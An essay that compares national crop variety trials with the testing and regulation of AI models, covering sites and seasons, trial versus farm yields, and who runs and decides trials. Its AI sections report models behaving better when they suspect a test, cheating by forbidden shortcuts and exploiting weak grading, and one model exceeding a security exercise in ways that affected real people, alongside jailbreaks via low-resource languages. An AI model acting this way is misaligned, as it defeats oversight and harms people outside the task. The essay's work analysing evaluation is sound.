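An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let the three variances be 0.10 for season, 0.05 for site and 0.40 for the remainder, in tonnes per hectare squared. With ten sites and one season, V is 0.10 + 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.145, so the standard error of a difference is the square root of 0.29, or 0.54 tonnes per hectare. Now take a candidate that truly yields 0.3 tonnes less than the check. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it will still come out ahead this often:

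| Plan (invented variances) | Number of trials | Standard error of a difference (t/ha) | Chance that the worse variety looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, 1 season | 10 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 40 sites, 1 season | 40 | 0.47 | 26% |
| Unlimited sites, 1 season | unlimited | 0.45 | 25% |
| 10 sites, 2 seasons | 20 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 10 sites, 3 seasons | 30 | 0.32 | 18% |

Twenty trials spread over two seasons are better than any number of trials in one. Talbot found the same pattern in real data. For perennial ryegrass cut for winter feed, he calculated the yield gap that chance alone would produce in only 2.5 per cent of comparisons between equal varieties. The gap was 11.2 per cent with seven sites in one year, 10.3 per cent with eleven sites in one year, and 8.0 per cent with the original seven sites over two years. Sowing three plots of each variety at every site instead of two reduced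 the gap by at most 0.3 percentage points in any species he studied.

### Two ways to be wrong

An office that decides from trial results can admit a poor variety or reject a good one. If it admits every variety that beats the check in the trials, the two errors are equally likely for varieties equally far from the check. Under the invented plan with ten sites and two seasons, a wheat that is truly 0.3 tonnes worse than the check gets in 22 per cent of the time, and one that is truly 0.3 tonnes better is rejected 22 per cent of the time. If the office instead required a lead of 0.3 tonnes in the trials, the worse wheat would get in only 6 per cent of the time, but the better one would be rejected half the time. Changing the required lead makes one error less likely and the other more likely, and only more evidence reduces both.

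Talbot's estimates for ryegrass suggest that official trials rejected many good varieties. With two sowing years at 11 sites, about half of the perennial ryegrasses whose true yield was 2.5 per cent above the standard would fail, as would about one in six of those 5 per cent above it. With one year at seven sites, 65 and 37 per cent would fail. These rates are high partly because he counted a variety as successful only if it passed on all four yield measures, which gave it more chances to fail than a single measure would.

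Patterson and Silvey (1980), in *Statutory and recommended list trials of crop varieties in the United Kingdom*, reviewed the statistics behind the equivalent cereal trials. According to Talbot, they also showed how to use the division of variance into sites, seasons and their combinations to plan where to put trial resources.

The German office spends those resources in stages. Hartung and colleagues report that a new wheat was tested at an average of about 11 sites in its first season, 13 in its second and 24 in its third. Of the 2,901 candidates in their data, the office dropped 55 per cent after one season and another 21 per cent after two. About half of the rest became registered varieties. The office therefore rejects most candidates on one season's results, probably including some good wheats that had a bad year. In return, it can test the remaining candidates at about twice as many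 sites in the third season as in the first, before making its final decision.

Selection of this kind also makes the chosen varieties look better than they are. A candidate that does well in its first season may be a good variety or an average one in a year that suited it, and the office keeps both. Hartung and colleagues measured this effect by simulating decades of trials in which breeders made no progress. When they analysed only candidates that had lasted three seasons, yields appeared to rise by 11 kilograms per hectare a year through breeding, while growing conditions appeared to worsen by the same amount. Both trends were false, and arose because the surviving varieties had been lucky early on and couldn't repeat it. The false trends grew when the researchers increased the variety-by-season variance, and vanished when they made the simulated office choose at random. They regard 11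 kilograms as an upper bound because the real office also selects for quality and disease resistance.

### What Europe's trial networks can detect

*Evaluation and optimization of wheat and maize national evaluation systems in Europe*, by Ramakers, Malik and colleagues, uses official trial data from seven countries from 2003 to 2018. Its variances are more favorable than the invented variances. For wheat, the variety-by-season variance ranges from 0.017 in southern France to 0.072 in eastern Austria, and the remaining variance ranges from 0.12 to 0.21.

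The plans rank in the same order with real numbers. With the eastern Austrian variances, a wheat 0.3 tonnes worse than the check would look better 23 per cent of the time after one season at ten sites. Using forty sites would reduce this only to 22 per cent, while adding a second season at ten sites would reduce it to 15. Extra sites help more in Germany, where the season matters less. The chance there is 14 per cent with one season at ten sites, 9 with forty sites and 6 with a second season at ten sites. The usual German wheat programme has three seasons and 17 sites (Ramakers 2025, *Analysis Code*), which reduces the chance to about 2 per cent.

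Ramakers and colleagues measure precision by the smallest difference that counts as statistically significant, which is roughly twice the standard error. This ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 tonnes per hectare for wheat and from 0.38 to 0.81 for maize. The wheat range equals 3.1 to 7.5 per cent of a high-yielding variety's yield. Over the same period, breeding raised wheat yields by an average of 0.84 per cent a year, so a new wheat would need between four and nine years of average progress over an older one before a national trial could reliably confirm the gain. The "clear improvement" that the law requires is therefore often too small for the trials to confirm in a single variety. Listing can still raise yields, because a rule that is right somewhat more often than wrong produces a better list over hundreds of decisions.

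Ramakers and colleagues conclude that most networks have about as many sites as they can use well, given two or three seasons of testing. Ramakers, Malik and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for a third crop, soybeans, in *Evaluation and improvement of two European soybean VCU networks*. Austria tests soybeans at a median of eight sites a year and France at ten, normally for two seasons. The smallest detectable yield difference is 7.3 per cent in Austria and 7.8 per cent in France. A third season would lower these figures by 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, while more sites would lower them only slightly. The French figures are based on only 20 varieties because the researchers had difficulty getting the data.

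Countries don't decide how many seasons to require on statistics alone. The Netherlands tests winter wheat for two years for its National List and for a third year for its Recommended List, according to Raad voor plantenrassen's *Protocol VCU winter wheat varieties* (2025). Germany cut its regular maize trials from three years to two in 1997, according to *Breeding progress of grain and forage maize in long-term variety trials*, and kept three for wheat. Yet Ramakers and colleagues estimate that the variety-by-season variance in Germany is larger for maize (0.037) than for wheat (0.021), which by itself would be a reason to test maize for more seasons than wheat. Each extra season also delays every good variety by a year.

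Countries can gain precision without extra plots or seasons by pooling their data. The EU's common catalogue lets a variety go on sale in countries that have never assessed its performance. To address this, Piepho and Malik (2025), in *Connecting variety trialling systems across two countries*, propose analysing two countries' trials together, which they tried with German and Polish maize.

The method works because networks have some varieties in common and a wheat that does well in one country tends to do well in nearby ones. In the German and Czech wheat data, 207 varieties were in German trials, 143 in Czech ones and 23 in both. The genetic correlation between the two countries, which would be 1 if the varieties' underlying merits lined up perfectly, was 0.87. A Czech result is therefore good evidence about a wheat's performance in Germany, once the shared varieties are used to work out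 how the two sets of trials relate.

Linking networks improved the precision of comparisons by up to 46 per cent for wheat and 27 per cent for maize, according to Wageningen University & Research's *European variety testing improves when countries link their data* (2026). Nearly all of this gain was in comparisons between varieties that had not been in the same network. In the soybean study, pooling lowered the smallest detectable difference by at most 0.64 points when both countries had already tested both varieties, and by 3 to almost 9 points when a country had tested neither.

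### Prompts, contexts and time after release

Asking an AI model more questions of the same kind is like sowing more plots in one field. Testing it in a new context, such as another language or job, is like adding a site.

In another invented case, a model wrongly complies with 2 per cent of dangerous requests on average, but the rate varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A tester who sends 1,000 requests in each of ten contexts estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.65 points. Sending ten times as many requests in the same ten contexts lowers the error only to 0.63 points. Spreading the original 10,000 requests over 100 contexts lowers it to 0.24.

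In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests, against less than 1 per cent in English. No number of English prompts would have revealed this weakness, but a tester could have tried the other languages when OpenAI released GPT-4, some seven months earlier. People found the weakness after release only because the earlier tests had left out these languages, much as a crop trial might leave out a site.

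Other discoveries do depend on time. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems and raised the score of an OpenAI model already on sale from 18 to 79 per cent, without changing the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) surveyed many such techniques, including tools and better prompting. Most improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

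The choice of test method still had a large effect on scores in 2025. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public for several months. Its best answers out of 32 attempts had earned 31.6 per cent of the marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. When Huang and Yang had the model repeatedly criticise and correct its own proofs, it solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 also solved five with the same procedure. A pre-release test that only selected the best of 32 answers would have badly underestimated all three models.

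Finding flaws in an AI model's safeguards depends on both elapsed time and testers' effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a filter meant to stop the company's models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In a two-month trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filter on every forbidden question. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The comparison is loose because the two versions differed. But a developer can hire more attackers before release, whereas a trial office has to wait for another summer, so some AI testing that seems to need another season only needs more testers.

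The comparison with seasons also fails because new ways of using an AI model don't even out as good and bad seasons do. The average of three seasons is a better estimate of a wheat's merit than any one of them. But a better prompt or a new attack remains available once someone has published it, so the most that people can get out of a fixed model only rises. The closer farming parallel is a new race of rust that overcomes a wheat's resistance, since an extra season of trials gives no protection against a race that hasn't yet appeared. Hartung and colleagues left plots without fungicide out of their analysis partly because resistance breaks down in this way.

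A seed office wants a good average and can tolerate some poor varieties on its list, whereas a safety regulator worries about rare, serious failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures daily. Averages over prompts and contexts reveal little about such cases, and the number of tests needed to rule them out grows quickly as the tolerable rate falls.

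A regulator could allow for techniques discovered after release by adding a margin, estimated from what happened to older models. Waiting a year before each release would work poorly, since many discoveries come only when thousands of people use a model. Suppose the regulator sets the limit on some dangerous skill at 50 per cent success, and outsiders raised the scores of earlier models by at most 15 points in the year after release. A new model that scores 30 per cent with the best current tools would pass, but one that scores 40 would not. The margin should be based on the largest past gain, because the average would be too small about half the time. This uses older models in place of extra seasons, much as linked trials use sites in a neighbouring country, and it depends on new models responding to new techniques roughly as old ones did.

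AI developers would also need common reference points. The German and Czech wheat trials are linked by 23 shared varieties, but each AI developer largely chooses its own tests, and a score in one developer's system card often has no counterpart in another's. If every developer also ran the same two or three older models through its tests, a regulator could put the results on one scale.

The 30-day window in the June 2026 order gives government testers time to try many prompts in a wide range of contexts, but little chance to see a technique invented the following spring. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 addressed this problem by calling for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had built up. The company counted in months because it had no better measure of how much these improvements added. The rule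 gives an AI model something like a second season of testing, though it begins after the model is already in use.

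## Whether a test predicts use

Adding sites and seasons makes a trial more precise, but it still only measures how varieties perform under trial conditions. If ordinary farms consistently differ from trial plots, forty sites over three years will give a precise answer that is wrong for farmers. Germany has good data on this difference because its plant variety office keeps decades of trial results and the government surveys farm harvests every year.

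### Trial yields and farm yields

Laidig, Piepho and colleagues (2016), in *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality*, compared official trials of 316 winter wheat varieties with farm harvests from 1983 to 2014. Trial yields rose by 2.04 tonnes per hectare, from 8.60 to 10.64, and average farm yields rose by 1.92, from 6.09 to 8.01. Farms therefore gained almost as much as the trials, but their yields stayed about 2.5 tonnes lower. The farm gain was larger as a percentage, at 32 per cent against 24, because farms started from a lower yield.

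Some other crops did worse. Laidig, Piepho and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops*, found that the gap in tonnes widened between 1983 and 2012 in every crop for which they had farm figures. In spring wheat and grain maize, though, the change was small enough to be chance. The table gives some of their results, with the gaps in tonnes calculated from their trend lines.

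| Crop | Gap 1983 (t/ha) | Gap 2012 (t/ha) | Gap 1983 (% of trial yield) | Gap 2012 (% of trial yield) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat | 1.9 | 2.4 | 24 | 23 |
| Grain maize | 2.6 | 3.3 | 30 | 24 |
| Spring barley | 1.7 | 2.0 | 30 | 28 |
| Winter oilseed rape | 0.9 | 1.5 | 25 | 29 |
| Six-row winter barley | 1.8 | 2.8 | 24 | 29 |
| Forage maize (fresh weight) | 11.2 | 18.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Winter rye | 2.7 | 4.1 | 39 | 43 |

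The 1983 gap for wheat is smaller here than in the 2016 study, which used trial yields only from the eight sites each year that also supplied grain for laboratory tests. Those sites were probably better than average, so the size of the gap depends on the choice of trial plots.

Rye yields rose more than twice as fast in trials as on farms. Laidig and colleagues think the most likely causes of widening gaps include a shift of land from crops such as rye to more productive ones such as wheat and maize, rising costs, and farm policies that favoured less fertiliser and pesticide. Farm yields of forage maize, which farmers chop whole for cattle feed or biogas, have since fallen further behind trial yields. According to *Breeding progress of grain and forage maize in long-term variety trials*, its dry-matter yield rose by 20 per cent in trials between 1987 and 2023 but fell slightly on farms, and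 the gap grew from 15 to 32 per cent. The varieties had improved, but demand for biogas nearly doubled the area of the crop after 2005, and farmers grew more of it on poorer, colder land and in less suitable rotations.

Part of the gap comes from the plots. The wheat plots averaged 11.6 square metres, so a ten-hectare field is more than 8,000 times as large, and it includes wet hollows, shaded edges and strips where tractors turn. Plants on the edge of a plot also get extra light and water, so maize examiners harvest only the two middle rows of each plot.

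Trial managers also choose good land and look after it well. In Britain, staff pick fields with relatively few weeds, according to *Recommended Lists (RL) winter wheat on trial* from AHDB, the levy board that publishes the Recommended List. The farming magazine CPM (2021) described these trials as getting "everything bar the kitchen sink" in inputs. Gosling (2025), in *How we decide which RL trials make the cut*, explains that staff score every plot from 1 to 4 before harvest and discard those that score 1, often because of drought or waterlogging. In the dry summer of 2025, the check varieties at a Norfolk site on deep silty clay averaged 13.86 tonnes per hectare, compared with a five-year mean of about 11.2 across all the trials.

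Discarding damaged plots makes the comparison fairer, because a variety shouldn't score worse for being planted in a wet corner. But it also makes the trial less like a farm, where the wet corners are harvested too. Similarly, dropping the trials worst hit by drought gives a drought-tolerant wheat less credit than it deserves.

Farmers have other reasons for harvesting less. Laidig and colleagues found that wheat varieties on farms had first entered trials 10.5 years earlier on average, compared with 3.5 years for varieties in the trials. Breeding was raising yields at a rate that made this seven-year difference account for about 0.4 tonnes of the 2.5-tonne gap, or roughly a sixth. Older varieties also tend to lose their resistance to disease. The researchers thought costs were perhaps the most important cause. A farmer stops adding fertiliser when the next kilogram costs more than the extra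 grain will earn, and the researchers cite estimates that a gap of 20 to 25 per cent of trial yield makes economic sense. Wheat's gap is already within that range, so much of it reflects sensible farming.

### When the levels are wrong but the ranking holds

A farmer choosing between two wheat varieties mainly needs to know which is better. The ranking stays the same if both yield 2.5 tonnes less on the farm than in the trial. It also stays the same if both yield 23 per cent less, though a lead of 0.5 tonnes shrinks to about 0.4. The gap does make trial yields a poor basis for forecasting the national harvest or planning a farm's budget. It changes the ranking only if some varieties lose much more yield than others.

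Laidig and colleagues compared the baking quality of 86 German wheat varieties in trials and on farms. The correlation between trial and farm results was 0.80 for both protein content and predicted loaf volume, and 0.93 for sedimentation value, a laboratory measure of protein quality. Within a single quality grade, most of the correlations were much lower. Trials are therefore better at separating elite bread wheats from ordinary ones than at ranking similar wheats.

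The evidence on yield is weaker because the survey reported farm yields only as a national average, which can't be used to rank varieties. Varieties are also harder to rank on yield, because lasting differences between them account for so little of its variation, compared with 69 per cent of the variation in sedimentation value. The best sign that the yield rankings were useful is that farm yields rose almost in step with trial yields, which would be surprising if the trials had been picking the wrong varieties. Better farming may explain some of that rise.

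Even a sound ranking can fail to predict what happens on farms. Between 1983 and 2014 the protein content of bread wheats fell by about 7 per cent in the trials and rose by 1.5 per cent on farms. Every variety at a trial site got the same fertiliser, but farmers switched to better-grade varieties, for which buyers pay more, and usually gave them more nitrogen, some of it late in the season, to raise the protein.

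Some breeders doubted that the trial rankings held on farms. *Plant breeder slams NIABlist trials system* (Harris, 1998) reports complaints from John Blackman, technical director of the British breeding company CPB Twyford. He argued that sowing date affects yield more than anything else, and so affects the ranking, but that the trials did not follow the dates farmers used. He also said the sites were in the wrong places, with two trials for 6,000 hectares of wheat in Northern Ireland and two for 213,000 in Lincolnshire. Blackman had varieties to sell and gave no figures for how often the ranking changed. Even so, an average over sites can mislead if few of the sites share the conditions most farmers work under.

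### Selection for the protocol

To be listed, a variety has to compete with check varieties under the official protocol, so it makes sense for breeders to run their own trials in much the same way and keep the lines that do best. Even if nobody cheats, many rounds of this selection improve the traits the official trials measure, while other traits may stay the same or get worse.

*Variety Testing for Organic Farming* (Belicka and Bleidere, 2005) cites a British grassland researcher who reported that many farmers wanted pastures that grow early in spring. The official British tests gave early growth no weight in grasses and little in white clover, so breeders had little reason to select for it.

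The problem is worse for organic farmers, who use no synthetic fertiliser or weedkiller. They want wheat that shades out weeds, recovers from harrowing and makes good use of manure. When Dutch researchers asked farmers and traders to describe an ideal organic spring wheat, the answer included long stems, a dense canopy and ears held well above the top leaf, where diseases reach them less easily. Smothering weeds gives a variety no advantage in a trial that uses weedkiller, and long straw is more likely to fall over when given plenty of nitrogen. A variety could therefore fail the official test and still be the best choice for an organic farm.

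Several countries responded with separate organic trials. Austria opened them for winter wheat and spring barley in 2001 and let breeders choose between the organic and conventional tests for the same fee. Switzerland began admitting winter wheats based on organic trials the same year, and by 2004 its catalogue included five varieties for organic use. The Dutch protocol for spring wheat required land that had been managed organically for at least three years. It added scores for traits such as recovery from harrowing, and examiners baked wholemeal bread without artificial improvers.

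Germany's experience suggests that the difference may be smaller than breeders of organic varieties fear. From 1999 the Bundessortenamt ran a second series of wheat trials at nine sites typical of organic farming, without chemical treatments or mineral fertiliser. Belicka and Bleidere report that the results matched the conventional ones so well that the office saw no need to describe the varieties separately. It concluded that organic farmers could rely on conventional results. But only eight of the 21 varieties in the 2005 series were still awaiting registration. Most of the others had presumably passed the conventional trials already, so the comparison is weak evidence about varieties that conventional trials would reject.

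Conventional farmers have the same worry about high-input trials. According to *RL changes afoot?* (Abram, 2024), British levy payers increasingly questioned the fungicide programmes of the Recommended List trials, which try to keep out as much disease as possible. Heavy spraying shows which wheat has the highest potential yield, but a farmer who wants to spray less needs to know which wheat copes best with disease. The list's managers had to decide how far to serve each purpose, and by then a high yield alone no longer guaranteed a variety a place on the list.

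### When the model recognises the test

AI developers can also tailor models to the test, because they know the published benchmarks and can train on similar problems or keep the version that scores best. Scores may then rise faster than usefulness, much as wheat varieties can improve more in trials than on farms.

But unlike a wheat plant, which can't respond to being tested, an AI model may infer from a test's contents that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become more common. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models.

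*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its behaviour audits, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) describes an examination of a version of Mythos 5.2 before release by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The institute's figure counts every case in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not this affected what it did.

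If a model suspects it is being tested but would have acted the same way without that suspicion, the test result is unaffected. cheema complains that the system card gives little idea how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when its instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result tentative because it came from a couple of days' work on a single situation.

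The same experiment suggests that evaluation awareness can distort comparisons between models as well as the measured rate of misbehaviour for each one. On a wider set of staged temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. Yet peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Suppose one model takes shortcuts in 20 per cent of runs whether or not it suspects a test, and another does so in 7 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and 34 per cent when it doesn't. The second model would look safer in tests but behave worse in use.

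A model that suspects a test can also behave worse than it otherwise would. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

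*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may more readily recognise a test. Trial yields of crops are nearly always higher than farm yields, so a farmer can allow for the difference, and a rough discount of a quarter works for wheat. A regulator can't correct a model's test results like this without knowing whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse.

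Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation could still do harm at work, because it could misjudge what is real there, as Mythos 5 misjudged which people were real in a test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence once a model suspects a test, because it may not continue in use. In tests of dangerous skills, showing a skill is likewise stronger evidence than not showing it, since a model can hold back an ability but can't display one it lacks.

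### Which crop remedies help

A trial office can keep its sites unannounced so breeders can't tailor a variety to particular fields. Similarly, AI testers can use questions the developer has never seen and replace them after each use. This works well against tuning to known evaluations, and it is cheaper than finding new land. It does much less about evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize an unfamiliar test by how artificial the situation looks.

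Offices can also sow candidates under code numbers so that scorers don't know which company bred them. AI testers could likewise hide a model's name from whoever marks its answers. This would protect against favouritism, but it wouldn't affect whether the model detects that it is being tested.

Trials on working farms come closer to solving the problem. They are harder to analyse, since soil varies more across a large field than across a small plot and standard calculations can understate the resulting error. But they include the weeds, wet corners and tight budgets that official trials leave out. For AI, the equivalent is to study what a model does for real users, with safeguards for their privacy. There is then no test for the model to recognise, but people have to use the model before anyone can study that use. Testers could also give a new model real tasks that people had set for earlier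 models. These would look less artificial than invented tasks, but would rarely include the dangerous situations that matter most to a safety regulator.

Another approach, which has no equivalent in plant breeding, is to make the model act the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic's published principles for its models, which cheema quotes, include this aim. As evidence, a regulator could require a comparison of the cases in which a model suspected a test with those in which it did not. With figures like AISI's, the comparison would be weak. If a model raises the possibility in 96 per cent of cases, 1,000 test runs leave only 40 in which it doesn't, and those 40 may differ from the rest in other ways.

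## Who runs the trials and who decides

A regulator needs the transcripts to compare runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. The developer currently holds them, and it has the most to gain from a good result. Seed authorities have a milder version of this problem. Breeders know their varieties best and own plots and machinery that the state would otherwise have to pay for, but they also want their varieties listed. Countries divide the work between breeders and officials in different ways.

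| | Germany | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the performance trials | Federal office | Breeders' society, under an official protocol | Coordinators chosen by an expert committee, or the breeder |
| Who decides | Federal office | Government | Government registrar, on the committee's recommendation |
| Who pays | Applicants, through fees, and the federal budget | Applicants, through fees | Applicants, through fees and the cost of any trials they run |
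| Who sees the results | The office and the applicant; growers see scores for listed varieties | Officials, the applicant and the growers' levy board | The committee and the applicant; everyone, once the variety is registered |
| Where an applicant appeals | An objections committee, then the courts | A tribunal | An independent panel, then the registrar |

### An office that tests and decides

In Germany the Bundessortenamt writes the protocol, organises the trials and decides whether to list the variety. Its staff have no varieties to sell, and they see every candidate in a crop every year. But the office judges its own work, so if it chose unsuitable sites for a maize variety, the breeder has to persuade colleagues of the people who chose them. German law therefore lets the breeder take an objection to a separate committee and then to court. A judge can find that the office broke its rules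 but can't recover the lost growing season, so a breeder who wins may still have lost a year or two of sales.

Breeders make many of the decisions themselves. They usually withdraw about half of the candidates after the first season of German trials, according to *Assessing the between-country genetic correlation in maize yield* (Malik, Buntaran and colleagues, 2022). A withdrawn variety is never formally refused, so the public learns little about it. This does no harm with seed, because nobody can buy the variety. But an AI developer could withdraw a model after a bad result, retrain it lightly and submit it under another name. A regulator would need to keep the bad result on file and ask the developer what had changed.

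### Breeders who run the trials

The British Society of Plant Breeders, the industry's association, runs most of the performance trials of farm crops in Britain. Officials control the protocol, check a sample of the trials and decide on each variety. They announce a proposed decision first so the applicant can respond. An applicant who still disagrees can appeal to the Plant Varieties and Seeds Tribunal.

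Official checks on the trials are fairly light. Under the government's *Procedures for DUS and VCU official supervision trials audit* (2024), officials audit 10 per cent of performance trials for major crops each year and 5 per cent for minor ones, mostly by correspondence. The trial operator fills in a checklist and returns it within four weeks, and the breeders' society and the levy board supply further evidence. A committee on the national lists receives a summary before anyone proposes decisions on the candidates. If officials chose trials at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance ($0.9^{10}$) that they audited none of the year's trials of a wheat grown at ten sites, but they can also target operators who have caused problems.

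This arrangement saves the state money, and competition among the society's members discourages favouritism, since a breeder whose wheat lost to a favoured rival would complain. But competition protects only the ranking. All the members would gain from a lower standard, or from a protocol that made new varieties look good beside old ones, so none would have a reason to object. It therefore matters that officials write the protocol and make the decision. A testing body owned jointly by AI developers would have the same strength and weakness, since the companies would watch each other for favouritism but share an interest in easy tests.

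### Committees that vote

In Canada, committees of people who work with a crop judge whether a new variety is good enough. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's template for these committees, *Model Operating Procedures*, calls for equal numbers of variety developers, growers and end users such as millers and grain traders. In the template's example, seven people from each group vote. Regulators may attend but not vote. The committee recommends varieties to the registrar by simple majority, so developers can't get a variety recommended or block one without support from growers or end users.

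Members often have a stake in the result, which the template allows as a feature of any expert committee. Each member decides whether to abstain. Fixing the criteria in advance is a stronger protection. The committee votes once on all the varieties that meet every criterion, which normally means matching the check varieties, so a rival can't easily single one out. Members use their discretion mainly when a variety has fallen short and its developer asks them to "set aside the rules" because of some other strength.

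CFIA also stopped committee members from voting that they did "not object" to a variety. Some committees had allowed this vote, which members often used when they were unsure, and had counted it in the variety's favour. Members must now support or object, and they may not abstain because they lack data. AI evaluators often report that they found no evidence of a danger, and a regulator could easily make the same mistake by counting such a report in a model's favour even when the evaluators are unsure.

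A Canadian breeder can run its own trials if it follows the committee's protocol, uses the same seed of the check varieties, lets committee members visit and submits all the valid data. The data stay confidential until the variety is registered and then become public. A breeder can appeal on grounds of procedural error, wrong data or personal bias. A panel of people with no stake in the variety hears the appeal in time for the next season, in case the breeder wins. The registrar makes the final decision.

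This gives growers and millers a say that they lack in the German system. It can also favour the trade over an individual farmer, who might accept poorer baking quality for a higher yield. The government has been reviewing its seed regulations, including the rules on variety registration, for several years, so the committees' role may change. For some crops, they already check only that the breeder has completed the required tests and do not vote on merit.

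### When the examiner is a competitor

In some developing countries, the public institute that runs the trials also breeds varieties that compete in them. India's coordinated trials, for example, rely largely on public research institutes and agricultural universities with their own breeding programmes. This is cheap because the institutes already have the land and the scientists. But a company has to send its seed to a rival, pay to enter, and accept that rival's account of how the seed performed. If the same ministry owns the institute and appoints the committee that decides on release, it has an interest in the outcome of any complaint it receives.

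Companies have a good reason to keep their best material out of the trials, though it's hard to prove that they do. In India they can legally sell seed that never entered the national trials, provided its label is accurate, and many private hybrids reach farmers this way. Companies may do this partly out of fear of a rival and partly to save time and money. Turkey relaxed its controls on private seed in the early 1980s, and foreign companies then brought in many more hybrids. The government also freed seed prices and imports in those years, so the looser controls can't explain the whole increase. Kenya avoids the conflict of interest by giving the trials to its plant health inspectorate, which doesn't breed crops.

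The same conflict would arise if a government building its own frontier model also tested private companies' models, or if one developer evaluated another's. Buyers would have reason to doubt the results even if the testers were honest.

### Listing across borders

The EU's common catalogue is a form of mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' listings without repeating the performance trials. This saves the breeder several years and a second set of fees, and farmers in small countries get varieties that no breeder would pay to test just for them. But farmers may buy a variety that no official has tested in their country.

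The German and Polish maize data give an idea of how large that cost is. Malik and colleagues analysed about 30,000 yield results from official trials between 1987 and 2017, including 43 varieties that both countries had tested. The genetic correlation between the countries was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.09. If $r$ is the correlation and merits follow a normal distribution, the chance that the better of two randomly chosen varieties in one country is the worse one in the other is

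$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

For 0.89 this comes to about 15 per cent, even if both countries measured every variety perfectly. At 0.72, near the bottom of the range that the standard error allows, it would be 24 per cent. One country's trials are a good guide to how varieties perform in the other, but they would lead to the wrong choice in a noticeable minority of cases, more often when the two varieties are close.

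A national average also hides regional differences. Malik and colleagues grouped the German maize area into five zones, and only one had a high correlation with Poland. The varieties tested in both countries may also make the result look too good. Nearly all of them entered German trials first, and companies probably took to Poland the ones they expected to do well there. A variety that its breeder never meant for Poland might do much worse.

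Another drawback of mutual recognition is that a breeder can apply in whichever country has the easiest test. EU law gives the other countries a limited defence. A government can seek permission to ban a variety if, for example, its own official trials show that the variety does worse everywhere in the country than comparable listed varieties. Canada instead consults its regions before it registers a variety. Committees in other regions can object only if the variety could harm the crop there. For example, a prairie wheat prone to fusarium, a fungal disease, might be registered for sale everywhere except Quebec.

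AI approvals would transfer between countries more easily than crop variety approvals in one respect, because a model that can break into a computer in Hanover can do so in Warsaw. Safeguards may not transfer as well, since people have bypassed them by making requests in languages the developer had neglected. The larger danger is that if every country accepted every other's approvals, a developer would have a reason to apply where officials were lenient or where the government regarded it as a national champion.

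### Who could test AI models

The SAFE AI Act resembles the German system in that a public body would do the testing, but its evaluators would work inside the AI companies. They could see a model during training, which a tester who arrives just before release can't do. The public body would have to compete with the companies for specialists, and its evaluators might grow sympathetic to the people they worked beside every day.

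The US government's testing centre, CAISI, would be a weak base for such trials. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny", still without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Its closer ties to the White House had also raised concerns about its independence.

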